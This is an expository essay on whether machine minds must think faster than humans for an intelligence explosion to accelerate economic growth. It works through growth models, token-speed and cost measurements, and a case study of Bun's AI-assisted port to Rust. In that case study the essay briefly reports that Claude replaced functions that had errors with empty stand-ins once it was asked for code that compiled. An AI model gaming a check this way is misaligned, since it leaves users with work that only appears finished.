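# Whether an intelligence explosion needs minds faster than biological ones to accelerate economic growth

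## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid escalation in the capability of artificial intelligence. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems do the research better still. Many people who expect this also expect the world economy to grow far faster afterwards. One common reason they give is that machines will think much faster than brains, so a century of invention will fit into a few years. But machines that think no faster than people might accelerate growth as much if they were cheap and numerous enough. Or growth might stay near its current rate, however fast the machines think.

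### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is usually dated to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

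Good's argument uses neither speed of thought nor economic output, though he discussed the pulse speed of computers and the value of such machines elsewhere in the paper. A machine that took a week to solve a problem a good engineer solves in a day could still qualify as ultraintelligent, provided its designs were beyond anything the engineer would ever reach. Good also didn't fix the size of each improvement. If every generation of machines gained half as much as the one before, capability would keep rising but never pass a ceiling. The argument therefore needs several more premises to show that the economy would grow faster, and speed is only one candidate.

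### What "faster than biological" can mean

When people call machine minds faster than biological ones, they may have any of four properties in view:

- Serial speed is how much thinking one mind completes in an hour, relative to a human. A mind with a serial speed of 10 gets through ten hours of human thought in one.
- Cost per unit of work is what it takes, in hardware and electricity, to get done what a skilled person does in a year.
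- Number and speed of copying cover how many minds exist and how long it takes to make another. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that a machine is different: training the first one costs a great deal, and the second costs very little, because its makers can transfer the contents of the first one's memory.
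- Quality of thought is whether a mind can reach results that a human would not reach with any amount of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is of this sort. It asks for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open how anyone builds it.

The speed of machine minds, the amount of work they do and the cost of that work can vary separately. A data centre that runs a thousand copies of one system at human pace does a thousand human-years of work in a year, and so does one that runs a single copy a thousand times faster. If a machine worker is the equipment and software that do one skilled human's yearly work, whether they run as a separate mind or as part of a faster one, then both data centres have a thousand machine workers. But the fast mind can finish in about nine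 hours a chain of reasoning that would take one slow mind a year, and the thousand slow minds can't match that unless the chain can be split into pieces. The fast mind's work may also be no cheaper, if it needs a thousand times the hardware of a slow one.

I think both enthusiasts and sceptics of intelligence explosions often go wrong here by showing that machine work will be cheap or plentiful and then concluding something about speed, or the reverse.

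### Growth rates and doubling times

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years,

which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. At 3.1% the world economy doubles in about 23 years.

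*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, an economy doubles every 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen times as large after ten years, compared with 36% larger after ten years at 3.1%. Davidson illustrates the difference with two past technologies. Electrification took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the pace it would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk. Getting from there to some 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken about four years. Not every field has to speed up. Fundamental physics could advance as slowly as before, so long as the total value of what the world produces grew at 30%.

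That is a claim about the level of the growth rate. Whether the rate is rising is a separate matter, and mixing up the two causes endless confusion. Here are three imaginary economies that all start at 100 and all grow by 10% in the first year:

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3%, 7.7% |
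| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 10% every year |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 110 | 132 | 171.6 | 240.2 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

An economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would have explosive growth, but that growth would be only exponential. If the annual growth rate instead rose from 3% to 3.1% to 3.2%, growth would be super-exponential, though it would be a long time before anyone called it explosive.

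Some super-exponential equations are singular, meaning they reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then happen before year twenty. No real economy can double infinitely many times. Solomonoff, whose own equations were singular, took the singularity as the usual sign that equations stop being valid as the date approaches. They may still describe earlier years well.

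Growth has followed both patterns in the past. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a longer companion to the summary above, Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to those data reaches infinity by 2047. But output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, and the data for that period are far better than those for antiquity. We can't tell which pattern will continue by extrapolation alone, so we need a model of what drives growth.

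### Two formulas

Most of the models in this debate combine two parts. The first is a production function, a rule for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × N^(1−α)

where Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), N is the number of workers, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that economists often put near one third. Double K and N together and output doubles. Double the capital alone, with α at one third, and output rises by only 26%. The next doubling of capital brings another 26% and costs twice as much.

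Davidson explains the reason with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who can use them best raises output. Once the world has ten billion, another billion adds little, because there aren't enough people to use them. If a machine can do the job of the person at the keyboard, labour becomes what economists call a reproducible input, one that an economy can make out of its own output, and the shortage of people no longer limits the value of the laptops. In the formula, N measures work done per year, so one mind working twice as fast adds as much to N as two minds working at the original speed.

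The second formula describes where technology comes from:

rate of new ideas = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort, A is again the level of technology, c is a constant, and the rate of new ideas is how much A rises per year.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they produce ideas only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate others' work.

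The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, c × L^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a research staff of constant size keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above zero, the same staff achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains as technology advances, and only a growing staff can keep the growth rate from falling.

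For technology to keep growing at a the same percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β) each time research effort doubles. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5, and doubling research effort goes with technology that is 41% better. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2, and technology improves fourfold. Research effort today comes mostly from people, whose numbers do not jump whenever technology improves. If better technology also meant more or better artificial researchers, L would rise because A had risen, and the size of r would matter a great deal.

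Measuring L in researcher-years treats ten researchers and one researcher who thinks ten times as fast as equal, since both supply ten researcher-years in a year. But λ was set below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and a single fast researcher has nobody to duplicate. If that is right, a tenfold gain in speed speeds up research more than a tenfold gain in numbers, and the equation, with its single L, does not include this difference. This is the most direct way serial speed could matter for growth in its own right.

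### Who thinks what

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, put the most emphasis on speed. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reproduces the central passage of Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from animals. He also considered a human-equivalent machine that would be "literally slow" because its hardware was weak, but thought this far-fetched. The roboticist Hans Moravec later put the idea into equations, in which knowledge speeds up computers and faster computers add to knowledge.

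Writers often group Solomonoff with these two, as Sandberg (2011) does in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*. The grouping is a little misleading, because Solomonoff's equations describe growth in computing power per dollar and in the size of the research community, human and artificial. They would work just as well with machines that think at human speed.

It belongs at least as much with a second position, that copyable minds are enough. The economist Robin Hanson holds this view because factories can make machine workers to meet demand, while humans have to grow up first. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, and Davidson also hold it. In Davidson's account, growth sped up for most of history because new ideas fed more people and more people had more ideas. This loop broke from about 1880, when families in rich countries began having fewer children as they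 grew wealthier. AI systems that could do all the work of inventing and producing would restore it, with machines in place of the extra people. Growth would then speed up because there were more minds, without any of them thinking faster than people did in 1700. Davidson is fairly restrained about the prospect, and in 2021 gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%.

The third position is that bottlenecks matter most. The economists William Nordhaus and Charles Jones emphasize whatever stays scarce when thinking becomes abundant. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one achieves little. The production function above has an elasticity of exactly 1. Davidson concedes in principle that if some task essential to finding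 or applying new ideas still needs humans, humans may hold up the whole process. The second and third positions therefore differ mainly over how much work machines will leave undone and how badly the economy needs that work. The first and second differ over whether the important work can be divided among many minds.

### Sandberg's survey

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected formal models of the "technological singularity". He found at least nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Many of the models use a simple equation in which a quantity X, such as knowledge, grows at a rate proportional to X^φ. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, but X reaches infinity in finite time if φ is even slightly higher.

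One model in the survey adds a term to the research equation for the capital that research uses. This model can produce singular growth with a fixed population if capital's exponent in research is larger than the rate at which ideas get harder to find. (Sandberg writes γ for λ and θ for 1 − β, and uses β for the exponent on capital.) Growth accelerates because equipment and technology accumulate, while people think at the same speed throughout.

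Sandberg's two main conclusions were that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that extremely rapid growth is likely if "mental capital", in humans or machines, becomes relatively cheap to copy. The second conclusion supports Hanson's side because it doesn't require minds to be faster than biological ones.

Sandberg's survey is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it rests mainly on how the equations behave. The historical fits are shaky. World population followed a hyperbola only until about 1970, and one forecast of human "mindsteps" used five data points. Sandberg also acknowledges that the fast growth in Hanson's model comes partly from assuming that computers improve faster than other technology, so copying minds isn't the only cause. And he found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. The survey is therefore much more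 relevant to what happens to an economy once cheap artificial minds exist than to how AI reaches that capability.

To find out whether speed is required, we first have to measure the speed, cost and number of machine minds separately. We then choose a model of what drives growth (machines that do the work, minds that produce ideas, or AI that improves its own software) and find the condition under which growth accelerates in it. Only then can we ask what serial speed adds, which depends on how far many slow minds can replace a few fast ones and on how much calendar time each round of improvement takes. Finally, we have to account for the work and inputs that more thinking can't speed up, and check the results against AI's effect on output so far.

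## Measuring the speed, cost and number of machine minds

### Serial speed

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the companies that serve them advertise how many tokens a model produces per second. We divide that figure by a human rate to get the model's serial speed relative to a human's, and the answer depends heavily on which human rate we pick.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) collected several possible measures of human speed. People speak about 160 words a minute and read about 300. Thinking speed is harder to measure because people think in fragments. In the study Steinhardt relied on, it was 380 words a minute when only the fragments were counted, and about 4,200 when they were expanded into full sentences. He chose 380 because most of the other rates are near it, and converted it to 500 tokens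 a minute, or 8.3 a second. Fast typing is slower than any of these, at about one word a second, according to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

Here is what three serving speeds come to on each yardstick:

| Human activity | Tokens per second | Model at 50 per second | Model at 400 | Model at 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 1.3 | 38× human | 300× | 710× |
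| Speaking | 3.6 | 14× | 110× | 270× |
| Thinking, in fragments | 8.3 | 6× | 48× | 114× |
| Thinking, in full sentences | 93 | 0.5× | 4× | 10× |

The same model can be 38 times as fast as a person or half as fast, depending on what the person is doing, so a speed ratio means little without that information.

When Steinhardt tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly his estimate of the human thinking rate. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that it would be between 0.5 and 20 times. He expected commercial pressure to push speeds up to about five times the human rate, beyond which customers would gain little. Ten hours of looking at trends in models and chips had left him very uncertain.

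That forecast is more than three years old, and by Steinhardt's own measure, models on the market already exceed it. Alderson, who writes about coding agents, recalls frontier models running at 30 to 60 tokens a second, already four to seven times Steinhardt's human rate, and says they have sped up faster than he expected. In 2025 the toolmaker Windsurf advertised a coding model, SWE-1.5, at up to 950 tokens a second on special chips. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Windsurf said this was 13 times the speed of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies about 73 tokens a second for Sonnet. In May 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu claimed 400 tokens a second for its GLM-5.1 High-Speed, according to *When a model is 5x faster, it's no longer the same model*. The Windsurf and Zhipu figures come from the sellers, and speeds also vary with demand. According to a comment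 on *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, one GPT-4 version ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and later at only 1,200.

Token speed alone doesn't show how much faster a model thinks than a person. Steinhardt warned that models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less than one of ours, though they also produce code and references that would take a person far longer to write than to think. If a service that generates 400 tokens per second is 48 times as fast as a person by token count, but uses ten tokens where a person uses one, it thinks only about five times as fast. Where possible, we should give a person and a model the same task and compare the hours each takes to finish, including the time the model spends waiting for other programs.

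### Why clock rates mislead

Some people argue for a much larger ratio. Synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second, and a modern AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, so they conclude that machines think at least ten million times faster.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates AI speed from the time a chip takes to produce a token. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number takes about 30 clock ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the matrices are large enough to use the chip well. A typical model needs about 200 of these multiplications in a row for every token, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second. At that rate, the machine's advantage over biological minds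 is sixfold, compared with ten-million-fold by clock speed.

The essay also claims that machine learning models don't think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, because a brain's computing capacity could in principle run such a model at 1,000 or more tokens a second. I don't think this follows. A brain can't actually run one, and the calculation measures how much arithmetic happens at once, which tells us about the number and efficiency of minds, not their speed. The essay's point about clocks holds without this claim.

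### What extra speed costs

The limit of 50 tokens a second applies to one way of running the model. In an earlier essay, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), Steinhardt calculated how much faster a provider could run a model by spreading each multiplication over many chips, and what that would cost.

Suppose each chip handles an R × R block of the matrix for a batch of R requests at a time, where R is the smallest size that keeps the chip fully busy. This takes about R³ operations. If both the block and the batch shrink by a factor of k, each chip has k³ times less work, but it spends most of its time waiting for data and runs at only 1/k of its full rate. The multiplication therefore finishes k³/k = k² times faster, but the hardware as a whole processes only 1/k as many tokens per second.

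When k is 5, each mind runs 25 times faster and total output drops to a fifth, which is how Steinhardt got from 5 times human speed to 125 times. One copy at the higher speed replaces 125 copies at the original speed.

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains why this relationship doesn't hold without limit. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI, agrees that each doubling of the cost per token would give a fourfold gain in speed if messages between chips took no time to arrive. But even the shortest message has a minimum delay, and in fast serving that delay dominates the time spent on communication. Steinhardt left latency out of his formula but noted that it would eventually limit speed. His figures for the A100 give about 0.7 milliseconds per token for a model with 160 multiplications in a row. The unavoidable delay is about 1.5 microseconds per multiplication,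 or 0.24 milliseconds per token. So on that hardware the k² rule allows at most a further threefold gain, up to about 4,000 tokens a second.

Different hardware could raise the speed limit. An engineer who commented on the clock-speed essay calculated that circuits with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon for a model of GPT-3.5's size. Another commenter doubted this because each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start. Even if the engineer is right, that much silicon would be too expensive for ordinary work.

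### Cost per completed task

To compare a machine with a paid worker we need the cost of a finished piece of work:

cost per success = (machine cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed

In an invented example, an agent uses $4 of computing on each attempt at a programming task, an engineer spends $16 worth of time checking each result, and half the attempts fail. Each success then costs $40. If the engineer would have taken two hours to do the task at $60 an hour, the agent costs a third as much. Someone who left out the failed runs and the checking would report a thirtieth. I think these two omissions account for many startling cost comparisons.

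METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes one way to compare agents fairly, which is to fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. This measure gives no figure for an agent that can't reach the target however much it spends, so we can't use it to price work that machines cannot yet do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how long a task an agent can finish at least half the time while spending no more than a set fraction of the human cost. With caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second, the length of these tasks grew about as fast as it did without a cap. Redwood also points out a selection effect, because models pass few long tasks and the ones they pass are probably the cheap ones. This doesn't matter for judging whether the successes were affordable, but a buyer also pays for the failures. If spending is capped at a quarter of the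 human cost and half of all attempts fail, a success can cost up to half of what a person would charge, not counting the cost of checking it.

Prices per token are much easier to find than prices per task, and one can fall while the other rises. If a new model's tokens are half the price but it uses four times as many, the task costs twice as much. This happens in practice because, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* observes, harder tasks often need more steps.

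Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. The posted price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the models' capability, prices fell about 40% a year, with estimates ranging from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu treated measurement error and which benchmarks were used. All of that fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. The data could not show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, and Zhu withdrew a result on this from an earlier version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show whether models had become more or less wordy.

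Other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and find much steeper declines in cost. Zhu cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found prices falling five- to tenfold a year, and Emberson and Roodman (2026), who found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI used the thirteenfold figure as a headline in September 2026. Zhu's results don't refute that figure, because the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

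Much of the gap comes from what each study holds fixed. Someone with a fixed job to do can switch to the cheapest model that can do it and see the price fall steeply, while someone who always wants the newest model may see no decline at all. A machine worker does a fixed amount of work, so the steep figures are the right kind of measure here. But they are based on benchmark scores, which leave out much of what a skilled person does in a year.

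### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700. The clock-speed essay estimates that each performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which makes the brain 35 times as energy-efficient.

Per token, however, an H100 uses less energy than a brain. The essay assumes that a large model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations for each token. An H100 in full use could then produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, spread over many conversations, at 0.07 to 0.7 joules each. A brain that thinks 8.3 tokens a second uses 2.4 joules for each. Real chips run well below full use, but at 40% the H100 would still use less than the brain, at 0.2 to 1.8 joules per token. If the model needs ten tokens for each one a person needs, the brain is again more energy-efficient over most of that range.

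A claim that brains are more or less efficient than chips needs to specify a unit of work. Energy per finished task is the relevant measure for cost. It equals the power draw multiplied by the time the task takes, divided by the number of tasks the chip handles at once.

### Number

The number of minds that can run at once is the available computing power divided by what one running copy needs. Steinhardt applied this to the computers that train a model, reasoning that whoever trained it will still have them afterwards. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the operations used in training could have produced about 9 × 10^11 tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is 3,400 years of thinking. For a model in 2030, he forecast 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

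The years counted here are years of thinking around the clock. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works less than a quarter of its 8,760 hours, so a human-speed mind that never stopped could do the work of more than four people. That gain comes entirely from working more hours, but it's easy to miscount as a gain in serial speed.

The training budget is a lower bound, because companies also build computers just to run models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how many users one rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve at once. Multiplying that by the number of racks gives the total number of users. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch that the computers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Many of those agents may do less work than a full machine worker, so the number of machine workers could be far smaller.

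### A worked case: the Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Claude took 11 days, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released.

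Sumner began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a guide for translating each Zig pattern into Rust, and then tried the process on three files. Then, for each of 1,448 files, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The writing took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the code worked at that point. Repairs took up most of the remaining time, starting with some 16,000 compiler errors and ending with a test suite of about a million checks. Sumner ran about 50 workflows in all. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 copies of Claude each, or about 64 in total.

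Three engineer-years of work in 11 days is about 100 times the pace of one engineer. Part of that gain comes from longer working hours, since computers can run all year, or 4.4 times an engineer's 2,000 hours. The remaining factor of 23 is split between the number of copies and the work each did per hour.

If all 64 copies had run without a break, each would have done only about a third of an engineer's work per hour. That probably understates their speed, since 64 was the peak. We can get a second estimate from the 690 million tokens they wrote. At 60 tokens a second, an assumed speed, writing that many would have kept 12 copies busy for the whole 11 days:

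| | 64 copies running throughout | 12 copies writing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 64 | 12 |
| Working hours relative to an engineer | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Work per hour relative to an engineer | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Total, relative to one engineer | about 100 | about 100 |

In both estimates, the number of copies contributed most and speed per hour contributed least. The second estimate is sensitive to the assumed speed of 60 tokens a second. At 150 tokens a second, number and speed would have contributed equally, with about five copies each working at nearly five times an engineer's pace. A single copy writing 60 tokens a second would have needed 133 days for the writing alone.

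The token count also overstates the useful thinking done, because it includes wasted work. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began to overwrite one another's changes, and Sumner had to stop them and change the instructions. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

At list prices the port cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced. That excludes Sumner's time (he spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process), 11 rounds of security review after the merge, and the repair of 19 known regressions. The three-engineer estimate is Sumner's own, and he says the project would never have gone ahead without AI. Bun also suited the method unusually well, because its tests didn't depend on the language it was written in and could catch most mistakes automatically. Controlled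 studies of programmers are a better guide to typical gains. But the port did produce working software. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which runs on Bun.

### Three cases

Real systems differ in speed, cost and quality at once, so the three cases below are hypothetical and change one property at a time. In each case, the minds are as capable as a skilled human and work the same hours, so one mind running at human speed counts as one machine worker.

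| | Serial speed | Equipment per machine worker | Minds needed for 1,000 workers' output | Total equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Human | $500,000 | 1,000 | $500 million |
| Case B | Human | $50,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Case C | 10× human | $50,000 | 100 | $50 million |

If the equipment lasts five years, and we ignore electricity and interest, a machine worker costs $100,000 a year in Case A and $10,000 in Cases B and C. The Bun port, at $55,000 per engineer-year, is between the two. If equipment costs fell at Emberson and Roodman's rate of thirteenfold a year, going from Case A to Case B would take about 11 months. If they fell at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would take four and a half years.

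Work is ten times cheaper in Case B than in Case A, but minds think at the same speed, so any difference in growth between the two cases comes from cost. Each mind in Case C thinks ten times faster than one in Case B. Because the work costs the same in both, any difference in growth between them comes from speed. A mind in Case C uses $500,000 of equipment, as much as one in Case A, but does the work of ten people.

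Case C leaves out the cost of speed, though providers usually have to pay for it. Under the k² rule, a tenfold gain in speed cuts output by a factor of about 3.2, which would raise the equipment per machine worker from $50,000 to about $158,000. Because Case C omits this cost, it can't be the reason if C grows no faster than B. C's advantage over B is that it finishes sequential work sooner. A chain of reasoning that takes one mind a year in Cases A and B takes about five weeks in Case C.

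## Growth when machine workers can be built

An economy can grow without new technology by investing part of its output in more equipment. Machine workers change how far this kind of growth can go. We hold technology fixed to isolate their effect, so any acceleration has to come from building more of what people already know how to build.

### Why investment alone runs out

In an example economy with roughly American proportions, each worker has $450,000 of capital and produces $150,000 a year. People save a quarter of output, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. The exponent on capital in the production function is 0.35, so 10% more capital raises output by about 3.4%.

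Saving buys $37,500 of new equipment per worker each year, while $45,000 of the old equipment wears out. Capital therefore shrinks to about $340,000 per worker, where output is $136,000 and the new equipment just replaces the old. If people then double their saving rate to 50%, capital rises to about $990,000 per worker and output to about $198,000, and growth stops again. Each extra machine wears out as fast as the last one but, like Davidson's surplus laptops, adds less to output.

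This is the Solow-Swan model, which *The Solow-Swan Model of Economic Growth* calls the benchmark in mainstream economics. Real economies keep growing because their technology improves. (Their capital also wears out more slowly than 10% a year. The higher figure suits an economy full of computers.)

### When output can buy workers

Now let machines do all the work, at a price of P dollars per machine worker. The production function from the first section becomes

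Y = B × K^a × M^(1−a)

where M is the number of machine workers, K is all other capital, a is 0.35 and B is the fixed level of technology. The American figures above give a B of about 1,576.

Owners will divide their money so that the last dollar earns the same return in either use. A dollar of ordinary capital adds aY/K to yearly output, and a dollar of machine workers adds (1−a)Y/(P × M). These are equal when 35 cents of every dollar is in ordinary capital and 65 cents is in machine workers. If W is the total value of both, then K = aW and M = (1−a)W/P, and putting these into the production function gives

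Y = B × a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) × P^−(1−a) × W.

Output is now proportional to W. Double the wealth and output doubles, however large the economy already is, because the new equipment comes with new workers to run it. Each year the economy adds s × Y to its wealth, where s is the saving rate, and loses d × W to wear, so it grows at

s × B × a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) × P^−(1−a) − d.

Economists call this an AK model, after an equation in which output is simply a constant times capital. With our values it comes to 0.25 × 825 × P^−0.65 − 0.10:

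| Price of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of wealth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (Case A) | $0.16 | −5.9% | none |
| $50,000 (Cases B and C) | $0.73 | 8.2% | 8.8 years |
| $5,000 | $3.25 | 71% | 1.3 years |

Growth is positive when the price P is below about $125,000, matches today's 3.1% at about $83,000, and becomes explosive (30% a year) below about $15,000. At any fixed price, growth is only exponential. For the growth rate to keep rising, P has to keep falling or technology has to improve.

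The minus sign in Case A applies to an economy with no people, where machine workers wear out faster than their output can replace them. If people were still working, investors in Case A would buy some machine workers, because one does $97,500 worth of work a year, a return of 19.5% before wear, while ordinary capital returns 11.7%. But each purchase lowers the return on the next, and the economy settles at about one machine worker for every ten people, with output 1% higher than it would be without the machines.

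People often conflate two price thresholds. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive the first from a nearly identical model. Machine workers are worth buying once capital per human worker exceeds P × a/(1−a), which here means a price below about $836,000. They can drive growth on their own only below the second threshold, $125,000. At prices in between, businesses would profit from buying machine workers, but growth would still gradually stop. Trammell and Korinek add that even if the price never falls, machine workers eventually become worth building if technology keeps improving and wages keep rising with it.

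### What speed adds

Cases B and C grow at exactly the same rate, because a machine worker has the same price in both.

Speed matters here if it changes the price of a machine worker. If engineers could run a Case B mind ten times faster on the same $50,000 of equipment, a machine worker would cost $5,000 and growth would rise from 8% to 71%. Fitting ten human-speed minds onto that equipment would have the same effect. In practice, speed tends to raise the price. Under the k² rule, a machine worker costs $158,000 when minds are as fast as Case C's, and growth falls to −1.4%. In this model, an economy that paid that price for faster minds would grow more slowly than one that kept using slow minds.

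### How much depends on saving and wear

| Saving rate and yearly wear | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 25%, wear 10% | −5.9% | 8.2% | 71% |
| Save 25%, wear 5% | −0.9% | 13% | 76% |
| Save 25%, wear 20% | −16% | −1.8% | 61% |
| Save 50%, wear 10% | −1.9% | 26% | 153% |
| Save 100%, wear 10% | 6.3% | 63% | 315% |

Growth in Case B is sensitive to the wear rate and the saving rate. If the equipment in a machine worker lasts five years, as the previous section assumed, it wears out at 20% a year. If 65% of wealth wears out at that rate and the rest at 10%, the average is 16.5%, and Case B grows at 1.7% a year, slower than the world economy now. A saving rate of 50% would more than offset the faster wear. People might well save more if investment paid this much, since a dollar of wealth in Case B produces 73 cents a year.

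### Hanson's models

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked what any new technology would have to do to make growth explosive. It would have to raise the return on the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once. Creating some excellent investments isn't enough, because competitors use up the extra profit by racing to be first into them. Investment must also, on balance, benefit people other than the investors. Free electricity generation wouldn't meet these conditions, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet them, but guessed that the accumulation of all technologies might do so in about a century and a half.

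Machine labour is the obvious candidate, and Hanson later argued for it himself. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, he wrote that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, while manufacturing is under a tenth of the American economy. He thought the likeliest machine worker was a computer model of a scanned human brain. The first might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He argued that making workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. He said this forecast didn't depend on how quickly machines grew more intelligent, and that machines as good as people at most important mental tasks seemed sufficient.

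*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an older paper by Hanson, gives a formal version. It splits capital into computers and everything else, and lets computers replace human workers once the computers are cheap enough. Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers, with population growing 1.5% a year, general technology improving 1% a year, and the price of computers halving every two years. Output grows 4.3% a year without machine intelligence, doubling in 16 years, and 45% a year with it, doubling in 18 months. If people kept a small share of jobs for themselves, so that labour's exponent fell to 0.05 instead of zero, output would double in 27 months.

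Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all inputs would less than double output. He chose this to be conservative, and it rules out the steady growth by accumulation that we derived above. Nearly all of the 45% growth comes instead from the falling price of computers. If that price is held constant in his formula, growth with machine intelligence is about 4.3%, the same rate as before. Growth accelerates because the economy's workers are now a product whose price halves every two years. That is a fall of 29% a year, slower than the 40% that Zhu found for AI services of a given capability.

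Some of Hanson's other assumptions also favour fast growth, since nothing in the model wears out and every machine is ready for use as soon as someone orders it. A variant in which technology improves with production experience is very sensitive to the exponent on human labour. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth has no steady rate. The model is therefore good evidence that fast growth is possible, but its estimates of the rate are unreliable.

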